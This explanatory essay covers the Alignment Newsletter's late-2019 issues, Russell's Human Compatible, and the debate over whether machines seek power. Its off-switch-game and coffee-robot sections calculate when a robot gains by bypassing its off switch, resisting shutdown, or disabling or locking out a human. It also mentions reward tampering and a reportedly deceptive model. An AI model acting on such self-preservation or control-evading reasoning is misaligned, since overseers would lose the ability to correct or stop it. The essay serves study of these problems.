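# The Alignment Newsletter, October to December 2019: Human Compatible and the year-end reviews

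## What was the Alignment Newsletter, and how much of its field did it cover in late 2019?

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want them to do. Rohin Shah started it in 2018, as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and edited it until 2022. The issues of October to December 2019 came out during a busy few months for a small field. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had just published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping machines under human control, and well-known AI researchers were arguing on Facebook about whether machines would seek power. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, was interviewing people who expected AI to turn out safe. The year-end reviews that followed offer a rough check on how much of this work the newsletter had covered.

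Shah began his PhD on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs), according to the biography for his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?* At the start of his fourth year, he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group that Russell founded. The newsletter grew out of weekly emails to colleagues there. Shah (2019) recalled in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* that the first issue, on 9 April 2018, went to himself and one test recipient. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers and two more writers.

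By the autumn of 2019, the newsletter had eight active summarisers, all of whom could choose to be paid, and a formal application process for new ones, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Georg Arndt had taken over from Shah as publisher, but Shah still wrote most of the summaries.

An issue opened with a few highlights and sorted everything else under headings such as "Learning human intent", "Forecasting" and "Other progress in AI". Each entry had a summary that named its summariser, usually followed by a separate paragraph of that person's opinion, so readers could tell summary from judgement. Sometimes two people gave opinions. In #78, Shah and a summariser named Matthew both doubted researcher Evan Hubinger's idea of giving a learning system direct access to the formula that scores it. Matthew guessed that this would make the system harder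 to train, while Shah doubted that an intelligent agent would divide neatly into a planning part and a reward part. Elsewhere in that issue, Shah strongly agreed with a post but warned that his agreement was not independent evidence, because the author had written the post right after talking to him.

The readership kept growing after 2019, passing 2,400 subscribers by April 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* (2021), and 2,600 by May 2022, according to a later version of the same entry. By then the newsletter was no longer weekly. Issue #172, which Robert Miles read for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* on 5 July 2022, was titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!" Shah explained that he had been busy for months and was also "a bit tired of writing it", and he would not promise to return to weekly issues. Issue #173, which followed on 21 July, is the last in the archive, *Alignment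 Newsletter*.

### Terms the issues took for granted

An objective, or reward function, is the quantity that designers build or train an AI system to maximise. In reinforcement learning, the system (the "agent") tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and the rewards. The next state depends only on the present state and action.

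Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is: a one-in-ten chance of 50 points has an expected value of 5. Since rewards arrive over time, an agent in an MDP typically maximises the expected value of a discounted sum,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps from now counts as 8.1. A "farsighted" agent is one with γ close to 1.

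Training can go wrong even when the objective is good. Shah's January 2020 survey, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, divides the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what people want. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective, rather than another goal that led to equally high scores in training. A system with such a goal may stop meeting the objective when it encounters a situation that its training did not include.

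### The issues of the quarter

The quarter covers twelve issues, #67 to #78. Issue #74 was posted on 20 November (Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*), so at a weekly pace #67 would have appeared in early October. A Christmas greeting in #78 suggests that it came out in late December. The scores below are readers' votes on the forum LessWrong, taken from the archive page of Shah (2018), *Alignment Newsletter*.

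| Issue | Lead subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| #67 | Test environments for inner alignment failures | 17 |
| #68 | Attainable utility as a theory of impact | 17 |
| #69 | *Human Compatible* | 60 |
| #70 | Helping people who are still learning their own preferences | 16 |
| #71 | Stopping agents from tampering with their reward | 12 |
| #72 | A map of open research problems | 26 |
| #73 | Finding catastrophic failures by learning how agents break | 11 |
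| #74 | Competence, alignment and coping with impacts | 19 |
| #75 | Learned models of Atari and Go; a MIRI employee's views | 38 |
| #76 | Dataset size and robustness; a benchmark for safe exploration | 14 |
| #77 | Double descent | 21 |
| #78 | A formal account of power; the year-end charity comparison | 26 |

Issue #69, a bonus issue "entirely written by Rohin", was the clear favourite in LessWrong votes. Votes are a poor measure of quality, and a book summary is easier to read than a paper on reward tampering, but the gap suggests that LessWrong readers came for Rohin's own writing.

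Inner alignment failure was still mostly a theoretical worry when #67 covered proposals for producing one on purpose. In one proposal, an agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Any key opens any chest, which uses up both, and only opening a chest earns a reward. If the training mazes have many chests and few keys, heading for the nearest key is an excellent strategy, and the agent may end up with key-collecting as its goal. In a new maze with many keys and few chests, it would then keep collecting keys it had no use for. The case is interesting because the agent's abilities carry over to the new maze but its objective does not. In June 2021, jbkjr and Langosco reported experiments on failures of this type, and included videos of them, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*.

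Issue #68 dealt with side effects. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argues that people feel an impact when their beliefs change about their ability to get what they want, or "attainable utility". It rejects the view, common among researchers, that side effects are unwanted changes to the world, such as a broken vase. A taxi driver who hears a passenger's address learns something and picks a route, but feels no impact, because the address doesn't change how well the driver expects to get what they want.

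A machine would need to know what people want before it could measure impact in this sense. Alexander Turner, who also wrote the work on power in #78, had tried a way around this problem with colleagues. Their agent considers a batch of randomly generated goals and avoids actions that would change how well it could pursue them. Smashing something irreversibly is likely to make at least one of those goals harder to achieve. The method limited damage in their tests even though the batch did not include the true goal. It is a little mysterious that this works, and at least one reviewer who admired the paper said so.

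Several issues in between covered ways to catch or prevent bad behaviour. Issue #71 discussed reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that scores it. The proposed remedy was for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by planning to rewrite that function. Issue #73 described a search for rare disasters that starts with weaker, earlier versions of an agent, because their failures are easier to find and resemble those of the finished agent. However, a more capable agent may fail in ways its predecessors could not.

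Issue #72 included a progress report from Ought, a San Francisco non-profit that studied how to delegate hard questions to experts whom the questioner cannot check directly. In Ought's experiments, a judge chose between two answers, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert with extra advantages. Ought hoped to find a set-up in which the honest answer reliably won. It found that participants did not develop good general strategies on their own, and that avoidable mistakes sometimes let malicious experts win. Shah called the work distinct progress but thought it too exploratory for big takeaways, which seems right.

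Issue #77 was mainly about double descent, a phenomenon in machine learning in general. Statistics textbooks warn that a model with too many adjustable parameters will fit the noise in its data and predict badly, but practitioners had found that bigger neural networks kept getting better. Double descent reconciles the two. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then may rise to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) illustrates this with polynomials. The fit gets worse as the degree approaches the number of data points, but it improves again at degree 1,000, when many curves pass through the points and the training method selects a particular one.

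Shah illustrated the peak with a small example. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, plus noise, and the model sees two data points. At (−1, 3) the true value is 2 and the noise is +1, so y is 3. At (0, 1) the true value is 1 and the noise is −1, so y is 0. A model with two weights can fit both points exactly only with weights of −3 and 0, when the correct weights are 1 and 1. Because it has fitted the noise perfectly, it will predict very badly. The noise would average out with many more data points. If the model instead had many more weights, there would be many exact fits, and the standard training method would choose one with small weights, which limits the error.

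The newsletter covered double descent partly because Hubinger had connected it to alignment. He argued that if larger models do better, it is because they find simpler solutions, and that this made "mesa-optimisers" more likely. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly a wrong one. Shah was not persuaded, because he expected powerful AI systems to face far more data than they could ever fit, which would keep them before the peak, where the argument does not apply. He also noted that most of the experimental results needed deliberately mislabelled data, usually 10–20% of it. He had earlier read the original double descent paper and dismissed it, but in #77 he told his readers that he had been wrong.

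### What an outsider's audit found

The highlights of #78 were Turner's work and a very long post by a donor who writes as Larks. For the fourth year running, Larks had gone through the field's output to decide where to give money. Larks had a background in institutional investment, and the method resembled an investment analyst's. The review lists what each organisation published between December 2018 and November 2019, with a short verdict on most papers, and compares this with what the organisation spent. Larks weighs these subjectively, without a scoring formula.

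Larks did use a formula for finances, dividing an organisation's cash and pledged funding by its planned 2020 budget to estimate how long it could keep going without new donations. CHAI had about $4.65 million and planned to spend $2.15 million, enough for about 2.2 years.

| Organisation | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 | Cash and pledges | Years in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6.0m | $6.8m | $9.35m | 1.4 |
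| CHAI | $2.0m | $2.15m | $4.65m | 2.2 |
| Ought | $1.0m | $2.5m | $1.8m | 0.7 |
| AI Impacts | $316,398 | $325,000 | $269,590 | 0.8 |
| GCRI | $250,000 | $250,000 | $310,000 | 1.2 |

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, does mathematical work on how idealised agents should reason. GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, studies a range of threats to civilisation, including AI. The numbers are approximate. MIRI's chief operating officer replied in the comments that its 2019 spending would be somewhat under $6 million, and told a reader who had divided the total among 18 staff that there were 30.

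Larks was generally not persuaded by charities that wanted reserves for much more than 18 months. Seth Baum of GCRI objected that short reserves may put off senior people, who have mortgages, families and better-paid alternatives. Another commenter argued that an organisation short of cash has more reason to pursue work that quickly looks impressive. The second objection is awkward for Larks because a donor who rewards visible output adds to the same pressure.

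Larks published the final decision in rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could make up their own minds first. Larks decided to give nothing to MIRI after many years of donations. Larks still called its work groundbreaking but could not "in good faith" donate, "given their lack of disclosure", and added that its budget was already quite large. CHAI, despite its ample reserves, and Ought would both get money because there were few other chances to fund technical safety work. GCRI would too, although its output had fallen in a year when it meant to expand, which Larks allowed might be bad timing. The last recipient was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects that individual donors could not easily find. AI Impacts would get nothing for the time being because Larks wanted to see its larger projects first.

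There is a decent case for judging by published work, since anybody can check it. Larks argued that inside information always favours the people one knows socially, and that funders in the San Francisco Bay Area were too ready to back a clever person who "gets it". That habit rewards good talkers, while past results are harder to fake.

But the method misses unpublished work, and in 2019 that was a real gap. MIRI's policy was to keep most results internal unless it decided otherwise. Larks granted that secrecy might be necessary if some results were dangerous, but observed that an outsider would see the same thing if MIRI had simply failed to produce anything worth publishing. Larks also admitted that refusing to fund secret work pushes researchers to publish things they think should stay private. Katja Grace of AI Impacts told Larks that most of her group's effort that year had gone into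 work that was not out yet. The method also puts new organisations at a disadvantage, since their value lies mostly in the future. Larks accepted this and thought that people who knew them well should fund them at first, as with start-ups. That is a sensible division of labour for a small donor with no inside contacts, but it means the review is weak evidence about which organisations were doing the best work.

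### How much the newsletter missed

Shah looked forward to Larks's post every year, and in #78 he called this one "a stark demonstration" of how much work his newsletter did not cover. He kept mostly to the technical alignment problem, with some governance and some general AI research. Larks covered organisations that worked on any threat to human survival, so his list includes work on nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids, replacements for soybeans in animal feed, and the ethics of population size. Few subscribers to an alignment newsletter would have minded the absence of those topics. Decision theory is a more serious gap. Larks discussed several papers on it, both from MIRI and from its critics in academic philosophy, whereas Shah wrote only one sentence about it in his own survey, saying that there was work on it and that he had not followed it very much.

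Shah recommended Larks's post to anyone with money to donate. For readers who wanted to understand what the field had been thinking, he said he might write a different sort of overview, "but no promises". He published that overview, the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, the next month, in a short version of about 1,600 words and a long one of about 8,300. He chose from around 500 articles and linked to more than 300, and he says the newsletter had summarised most of them.

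The newsletter covered the field well as Shah defined it, though that standard favours the newsletter because he also wrote it. He said he had barely covered interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained network), uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy, because he had not followed them closely enough to summarise them. He also left out most papers whose contribution was a better score on some measure, because he thought there was little to say about them in a yearly review beyond the score. Anyone who relied on Shah alone would have understood the arguments well but known less about the engineering.

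The review names no authors or organisations. Shah suggested that readers use this to judge arguments by their content rather than by their trust in whoever made them. He arranged the material by how ideas connect, and the middle of the review reads almost as a single argument. Learning everything that people value looks very hard, so one might settle for an agent that reliably tries to keep people in control. To check that it does so even in the worst case, one could train an adversary to look for situations in which it does not. The adversary would need to be more capable than the agent, or it would miss some. This calls for methods of supervision that still work when the system is cleverer than its supervisors. One candidate is debate, in which two copies of an AI argue before a human judge. Another is iterated amplification, which breaks hard questions into smaller ones that an AI can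 help to answer. Larks's review groups the same papers by organisation, so readers could not follow this chain of reasoning there. But a donor could not use Shah's arrangement, and a newcomer would struggle to find out from it who believed what.

Both kinds of review had successors. Issue #130, 52 issues after the Christmas issue, pointed readers to a new round of them, and Larks published further comparisons for 2020 and 2021. From 2023, Gavin Leech and a changing group of collaborators published what they call shallow reviews, including one of technical AI safety in 2025. These are organized by research agenda, which is closer to Shah's approach, but they also name the people and funders, as Larks did.

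The weekly digest has changed more. The AI Safety Newsletter (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, had reached issue #85 by late 2026. Its headlines that year covered midterm elections, cyberattacks, a White House accord and models escaping from the companies that built them.

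## What does Human Compatible propose, and would it keep machines under human control?

*Human Compatible* appeared in October 2019. In it, Stuart Russell, who had co-written the best-known textbook on AI, told his colleagues that their field had defined its central problem wrongly. CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called the book the most important he had read in quite some time. Penguin's 2023 reissue added an afterword.

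Rohin Shah's review in issue #69 is a better guide to whether the proposal works than the jacket quotes, because he worked at Russell's research centre and accepted the main idea, yet spent most of his opinion on disagreements. Roughly, the proposal works in theory if the machine starts with sensible beliefs about people. Most of the debate since has been about how much that condition requires.

### The argument of the book

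Russell calls the basic worry the gorilla problem. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, his textbook with Peter Norvig, notes that the human and gorilla lines split about seven million years ago and that gorillas now have essentially no control over their future. People might likewise lose control of their future to more intelligent machines. But people design the machines, so Russell treats a loss of control as a design failure, and he thinks he has identified its cause.

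The fault lies in what Russell calls the standard model, in which we judge a machine's intelligence by how well we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, and then we supply the objectives. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that economics, control theory, operations research and statistics all "have the same bug". His example was a self-driving car that you ask to take you to the airport. The hospital then calls to say that your child is in the emergency room. You no longer want to go to the airport, but under the standard model getting you there is still the car's only objective.

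While machines are weak, designers can deal with a wrong objective by resetting the system and trying another. Russell said that giving a wrong objective to a machine more capable than its designers sets up a chess match that people would lose. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food and his family. Pulling the plug may not help, because a machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to stay on, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

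Russell's main real-life example is social media. He says that algorithms built to maximise clicks have pushed users towards political extremes, where their clicks are easier to predict. The incentives make this plausible, but only evidence from real platforms could show whether it happened.

Russell does not want to stop AI research, partly because the potential benefits are so large. Raising everyone to the living standard of a well-off American would add wealth with a present value of $13.5 quadrillion, by the book's estimate. This figure assumes extra annual output of about nine times a $75 trillion world economy, discounted at 5%.

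### Assistance games

Russell's alternative is a machine that pursues our objectives without being sure what they are. He sets out three principles for it, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, had already expressed mathematically. Researchers now call this formulation an assistance game.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as a Markov decision process with two players. At each step, the human takes an action a_H and the robot takes an action a_R. The state s changes, and both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The symbol θ stands for whatever the robot would need to know about the human's goal. In a coding task, it might be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass. Both players maximise the expected discounted sum of the shared reward, but only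 the human can see θ.

| Russell's principle | Where it appears in the game |
|---|---|
| The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences | Both players receive one reward, and it is the human's |
| The machine starts out unsure what those preferences are | The robot has only probabilities over θ |
| Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them | The robot updates its probabilities by watching the human act |

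Because the reward belongs to the human, the robot gains when the human drinks coffee and gets nothing for drinking coffee itself. The set-up also changes how the human should behave, because someone who knows a robot is watching can do better by teaching it than by doing the task as if alone. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) saw this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they solved larger games than before. The human chose instructive actions, and the robot interpreted them as lessons.

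In the formal game, unlike in the book, the human knows θ. Russell insisted in the podcast that people do not know their own preferences. He had never tried durian, for example, which some people love and others find disgusting, so he could not say whether he would like it. A robot that assumes its owner fully knows their own preferences will infer too much from the owner's choices.

### The off-switch game with numbers

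In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced the question of control to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; shut itself down, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to approve the action or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human approves the action when it is good and presses the off switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot gains 6 by leaving the switch alone.

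If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, the robot loses some of the good outcomes and suffers some of the bad ones, so waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. That beats acting as long as e is below 6/13, about 0.46, so the robot will still defer to a human who is wrong nearly half the time.

The picture changes when the robot is more confident.

| | 70% sure the action is good | 99% sure |
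|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 9.7 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 7 | 9.9 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 7 − 13e | 9.9 − 10.1e |
| Robot waits if e is below | 0.46 | 0.02 |

A machine that is 99% sure its action is what the human wants does not gain by deferring to a human who errs one time in fifty, and one that is 100% sure does not gain by deferring to a human who errs at all. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, a machine gains by leaving its off switch working exactly when it is unsure what the human wants. This is true if the human is perfectly rational, but if the human can make mistakes, the machine's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also found uncertainty necessary, using a different model in which the robot estimates the human's preferences from messages.

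A fixed error rate is a bit crude, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the human as approving an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β at 10, the human approves the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. The robot that is 70% sure would then get about 4.4 by waiting and 1 by acting, so it waits. The robot that is 99% sure would get 7.2 by waiting and 9.7 by acting, so it acts.

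Sometimes we would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a car driving a toddler alone to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that wrongly treats its owner as a toddler will apply the same reasoning.

Designers cannot fix this by making the robot uncertain about everything. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and help less, and the loss in usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

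### What if the robot's beliefs are wrong?

The obvious weak point is that the robot works out the value of deferring from its own beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the effect of a single programming error in a game where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54.

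This faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but both values it considers possible are better than the 1 for the safe action and the 0 for shutting down, so the human's orders can no longer change its choice. In the 5% of games where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all games, more than the human can gain in the rest of the game.

Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown order, which brought the game's value back to 0.9. But once the game offered a path that avoided the place where the button worked, the faulty robot took it. Carey concluded that a shutdown button should not depend on the robot having the right beliefs, because the button is meant for use when everything else has failed. That seems correct, and it is hard to see how an assistance game alone could meet this standard.

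Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI makes the other well-known objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. A robot that defers because it has something to learn will stop deferring once it has learned it. A farsighted robot can anticipate this and may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning.

In the example above, suppose the robot has a fourth option, which is to disable the switch, do nothing risky, and watch the human until the value of the action is clear before deciding. If watching is reliable and loses no value, this option is worth 7, the same as waiting for a perfect human. Waiting for a real human is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot prefers to disable the switch if there is any chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation themselves, since their result assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.

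Shah made much the same point about the off-switch game but was not very worried by it. He wrote that a robot that does nothing until it knows how to be useful is "hardly a catastrophic outcome". If the robot's beliefs about people are sound, by the time it has nothing left to learn it will know that people dislike being killed, and acting on that knowledge should go well. He thought both objections matter only if nobody can give the robot even a reasonable starting set of probabilities, which he called quite a strong claim.

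Russell answers in the book that the robot should never give any hypothesis zero probability. It could start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain people's behaviour badly.

Suppose the robot is 99% sure its action is good, the human errs 1% of the time, and the robot sees the human reach for the switch. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is bad rises from 1% to 50%. Acting now has an expected value of −5, so the robot stops. If the robot had started with exactly zero probability that the action was bad, that probability would have stayed at zero, and the robot would have attributed the human's alarm to error every time.

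Starting just above zero is not much better at first. If the robot began at one in a million, the human's first attempt would raise the probability to about one in ten thousand, and the robot would carry on. Three independent attempts would bring it close to even odds. Russell's rule therefore guarantees that the robot can learn, but not that it will learn before it does something irreversible.

Shah thought the approach could work in principle, but that keeping track of so many hypotheses might take too much computation. He also thought it was unclear how the method would handle preferences that change over time. According to Shah, Russell wanted more research on both problems.

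Russell and Yudkowsky argued the matter directly in 2022, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so it finds that out and then makes the paperclips. Russell replied that this could happen only if someone had designed the AI to assign zero probability to every goal without paperclips. He added that an AI whose idea of human values was 0.1% off would still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

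Yudkowsky responded that any learning rule anyone knows how to write down would end up far from human values, even after the AI had seen all the useful evidence. If somebody did find a perfect rule, it would produce a machine that nobody needs to switch off, but not necessarily one that people can switch off.

According to the blog post, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky has the better argument on the narrower question of the off switch, because an AI that defers to humans out of uncertainty will defer less as it becomes more certain. With his 0.1% figure, Russell also assumes that small errors in the objective do little damage, but King Midas's wish was nearly right and still ended in disaster.

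### When the human sees only part of the situation

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth. Real users often know less than the system they are supervising. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), co-written with Russell, studies this case and finds that the robot may bypass the switch even when its beliefs are correct and the human is perfectly rational.

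In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
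| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth 1.75, more than any other policy.

The user is better off in this example, and the worst that legacy code can do is fail harmlessly. But the original result no longer holds, and the natural fixes can backfire. Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information, or letting the human and the assistant exchange a limited number of messages, can make the assistant defer less.

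One response is to reward deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this for a version of the same game, using a small set of reward functions that guarantees the assistant accepts correction. This is closer to what Carey asked for, although the designers then have to get those rewards right.

### Shah's wider disagreements

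Russell expected that powerful AI would need several conceptual breakthroughs, such as in understanding language and accumulating knowledge. Shah thought it might come from learning alone, and he has been right so far, since the leading systems are trained networks. That is a difficulty for Russell's proposal, because a programmer can write "uncertain about θ" into a hand-built planner, but nobody knows how to write it into a network whose goals, if it has any, come out of training. The book does not discuss inner alignment, and Shah suspected that the problem would not arise in the kind of AI Russell had in mind.

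Shah also thought it would be extremely hard to build a fully correct model of how behaviour reflects preferences. Russell knew this was difficult. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, an observer who assumed people are perfectly rational would have had to conclude that Lee wanted to lose. Russell proposed starting with easy choices. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money, and a machine can build on cases like that.

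*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even a perfectly rational human can leave a robot unsure of what they want. Suppose a cook is equally likely to be making bread or cake. For bread, the only sensible first step is to fetch flour, while for cake, fetching flour or eggs is equally sensible. If the cook fetches flour, the probability of bread rises to two thirds, and a more rational cook would not raise it further. A cook who knows the robot is watching could fetch the yeast first to show that they are making bread, so it helps if the human teaches.

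Serving many people is harder still, and the book leaves that problem largely open. If Harriet is running late to meet Ivan, a robot loyal only to her might arrange for Ivan to be even later. A robot that weighed everyone's welfare equally would leave for Somalia, where people need more help, so nobody would buy one. Russell doubted that laws would solve this, because a superintelligent machine would find the loopholes. Shah was more hopeful that ordinary social penalties would keep working if everyone had such a machine, although he thought this depended on whether AI made it easier to break norms or to catch people breaking them.

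### Assistance games at scale

For years, researchers had solved these games only in toy settings with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues raised the number above 10⁴⁰⁰ in a version of the building game Minecraft. The player sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer the blueprint from the player's actions. Each correct block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

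An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method ended up building almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to compare plans. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

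Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. When a player broke one misplaced block, it would remove similar ones.

This partly answers Shah's doubt about computation, but it does not test the objections about control. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant began with roughly the right expectations. The experiments also measured helpfulness, not whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

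The next step is to apply assistance games to language models. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating a conversation as the game, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging at the end whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to fool the user, because the judge knows the real task. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) observed that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents, and proposed tracking a changing list of possible goals written in plain English. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an assistance game for a modest but practical purpose, deciding when an agent should ask the user what they meant.

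Russell has not changed his mind about the main point. In October 2026 OpenAI had just scrapped a model, planned as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell said, "I think it's about time," in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian report of that interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. He reportedly thinks it leads people to aim for machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable.

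A month later, Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported his complaint that developers train chatbots to please their users, even when that makes the chatbots less accurate. He still wants AI systems to remain uncertain about their goals, and now adds that when they lack information, they should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's. In the meantime, he wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they do with airliners.

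## Would a machine with almost any goal seek power?

Russell's case against fixed objectives depends on the claim that a machine will do better at any objective by staying switched on. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the broader claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival, money and computing power. Steve Omohundro argued for the broader claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in 2012: a convergent means is one that raises an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it.

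Protecting the goal itself is another such means. If someone makes a paperclip maximiser start minimising paperclips, the world will probably end up with fewer of them, so the maximiser has a reason to prevent the change. The example comes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

In many simple settings, an ideal planner with almost any goal would seek power. It is much less clear how this applies to trained systems, since nobody picks their goals at random.

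### The coffee robot

On 26 September 2019, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover by confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution gave humans, whereas machines did not evolve. A long argument followed on Facebook, and LessWrong has the transcript, titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

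Russell replied with a small Markov decision process (MDP) in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

Some made-up numbers show when this works. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the human switches the robot off with probability 0.01, and the delay from disabling the human first cuts the coffee's value to 0.999.

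| Robot's plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee and take the risk | 0.99 |
| Disable the human, then fetch it | 0.999 |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.01 for harming the human | 0.989 |
| Lock the human out of the kitchen, then fetch it (value 0.998 after the delay) | 0.998 |

Disabling the human is better for the robot by 0.009. Russell's "however small" is true only if pressing the button has no downside for the robot. With this delay, the robot would leave the human alone if the risk were below 0.001.

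LeCun made five replies. He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself. He said only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He thought competent designers would also include a way to add new terms to the objective when problems came up. He argued that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. Finally, he claimed that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

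The reply about safeguards is correct but incomplete. Any penalty above 0.009 stops the robot from disabling the human, but a designer who thought only about injuries would put no penalty on locking the kitchen door, which would then be the robot's best plan. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute made the more general objection that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. He added that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

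The first reply depends on the job being short. Suppose the robot fetches one cup a day for a year, and each day there is a 1% chance that the human switches it off for good. It would deliver about 96 cups on average if it accepts the risk, and 365 if it disables the human at the start. The penalty would have to be worth about 269 cups to deter the robot, so a penalty that is more than enough for one errand would be too small for a permanent job.

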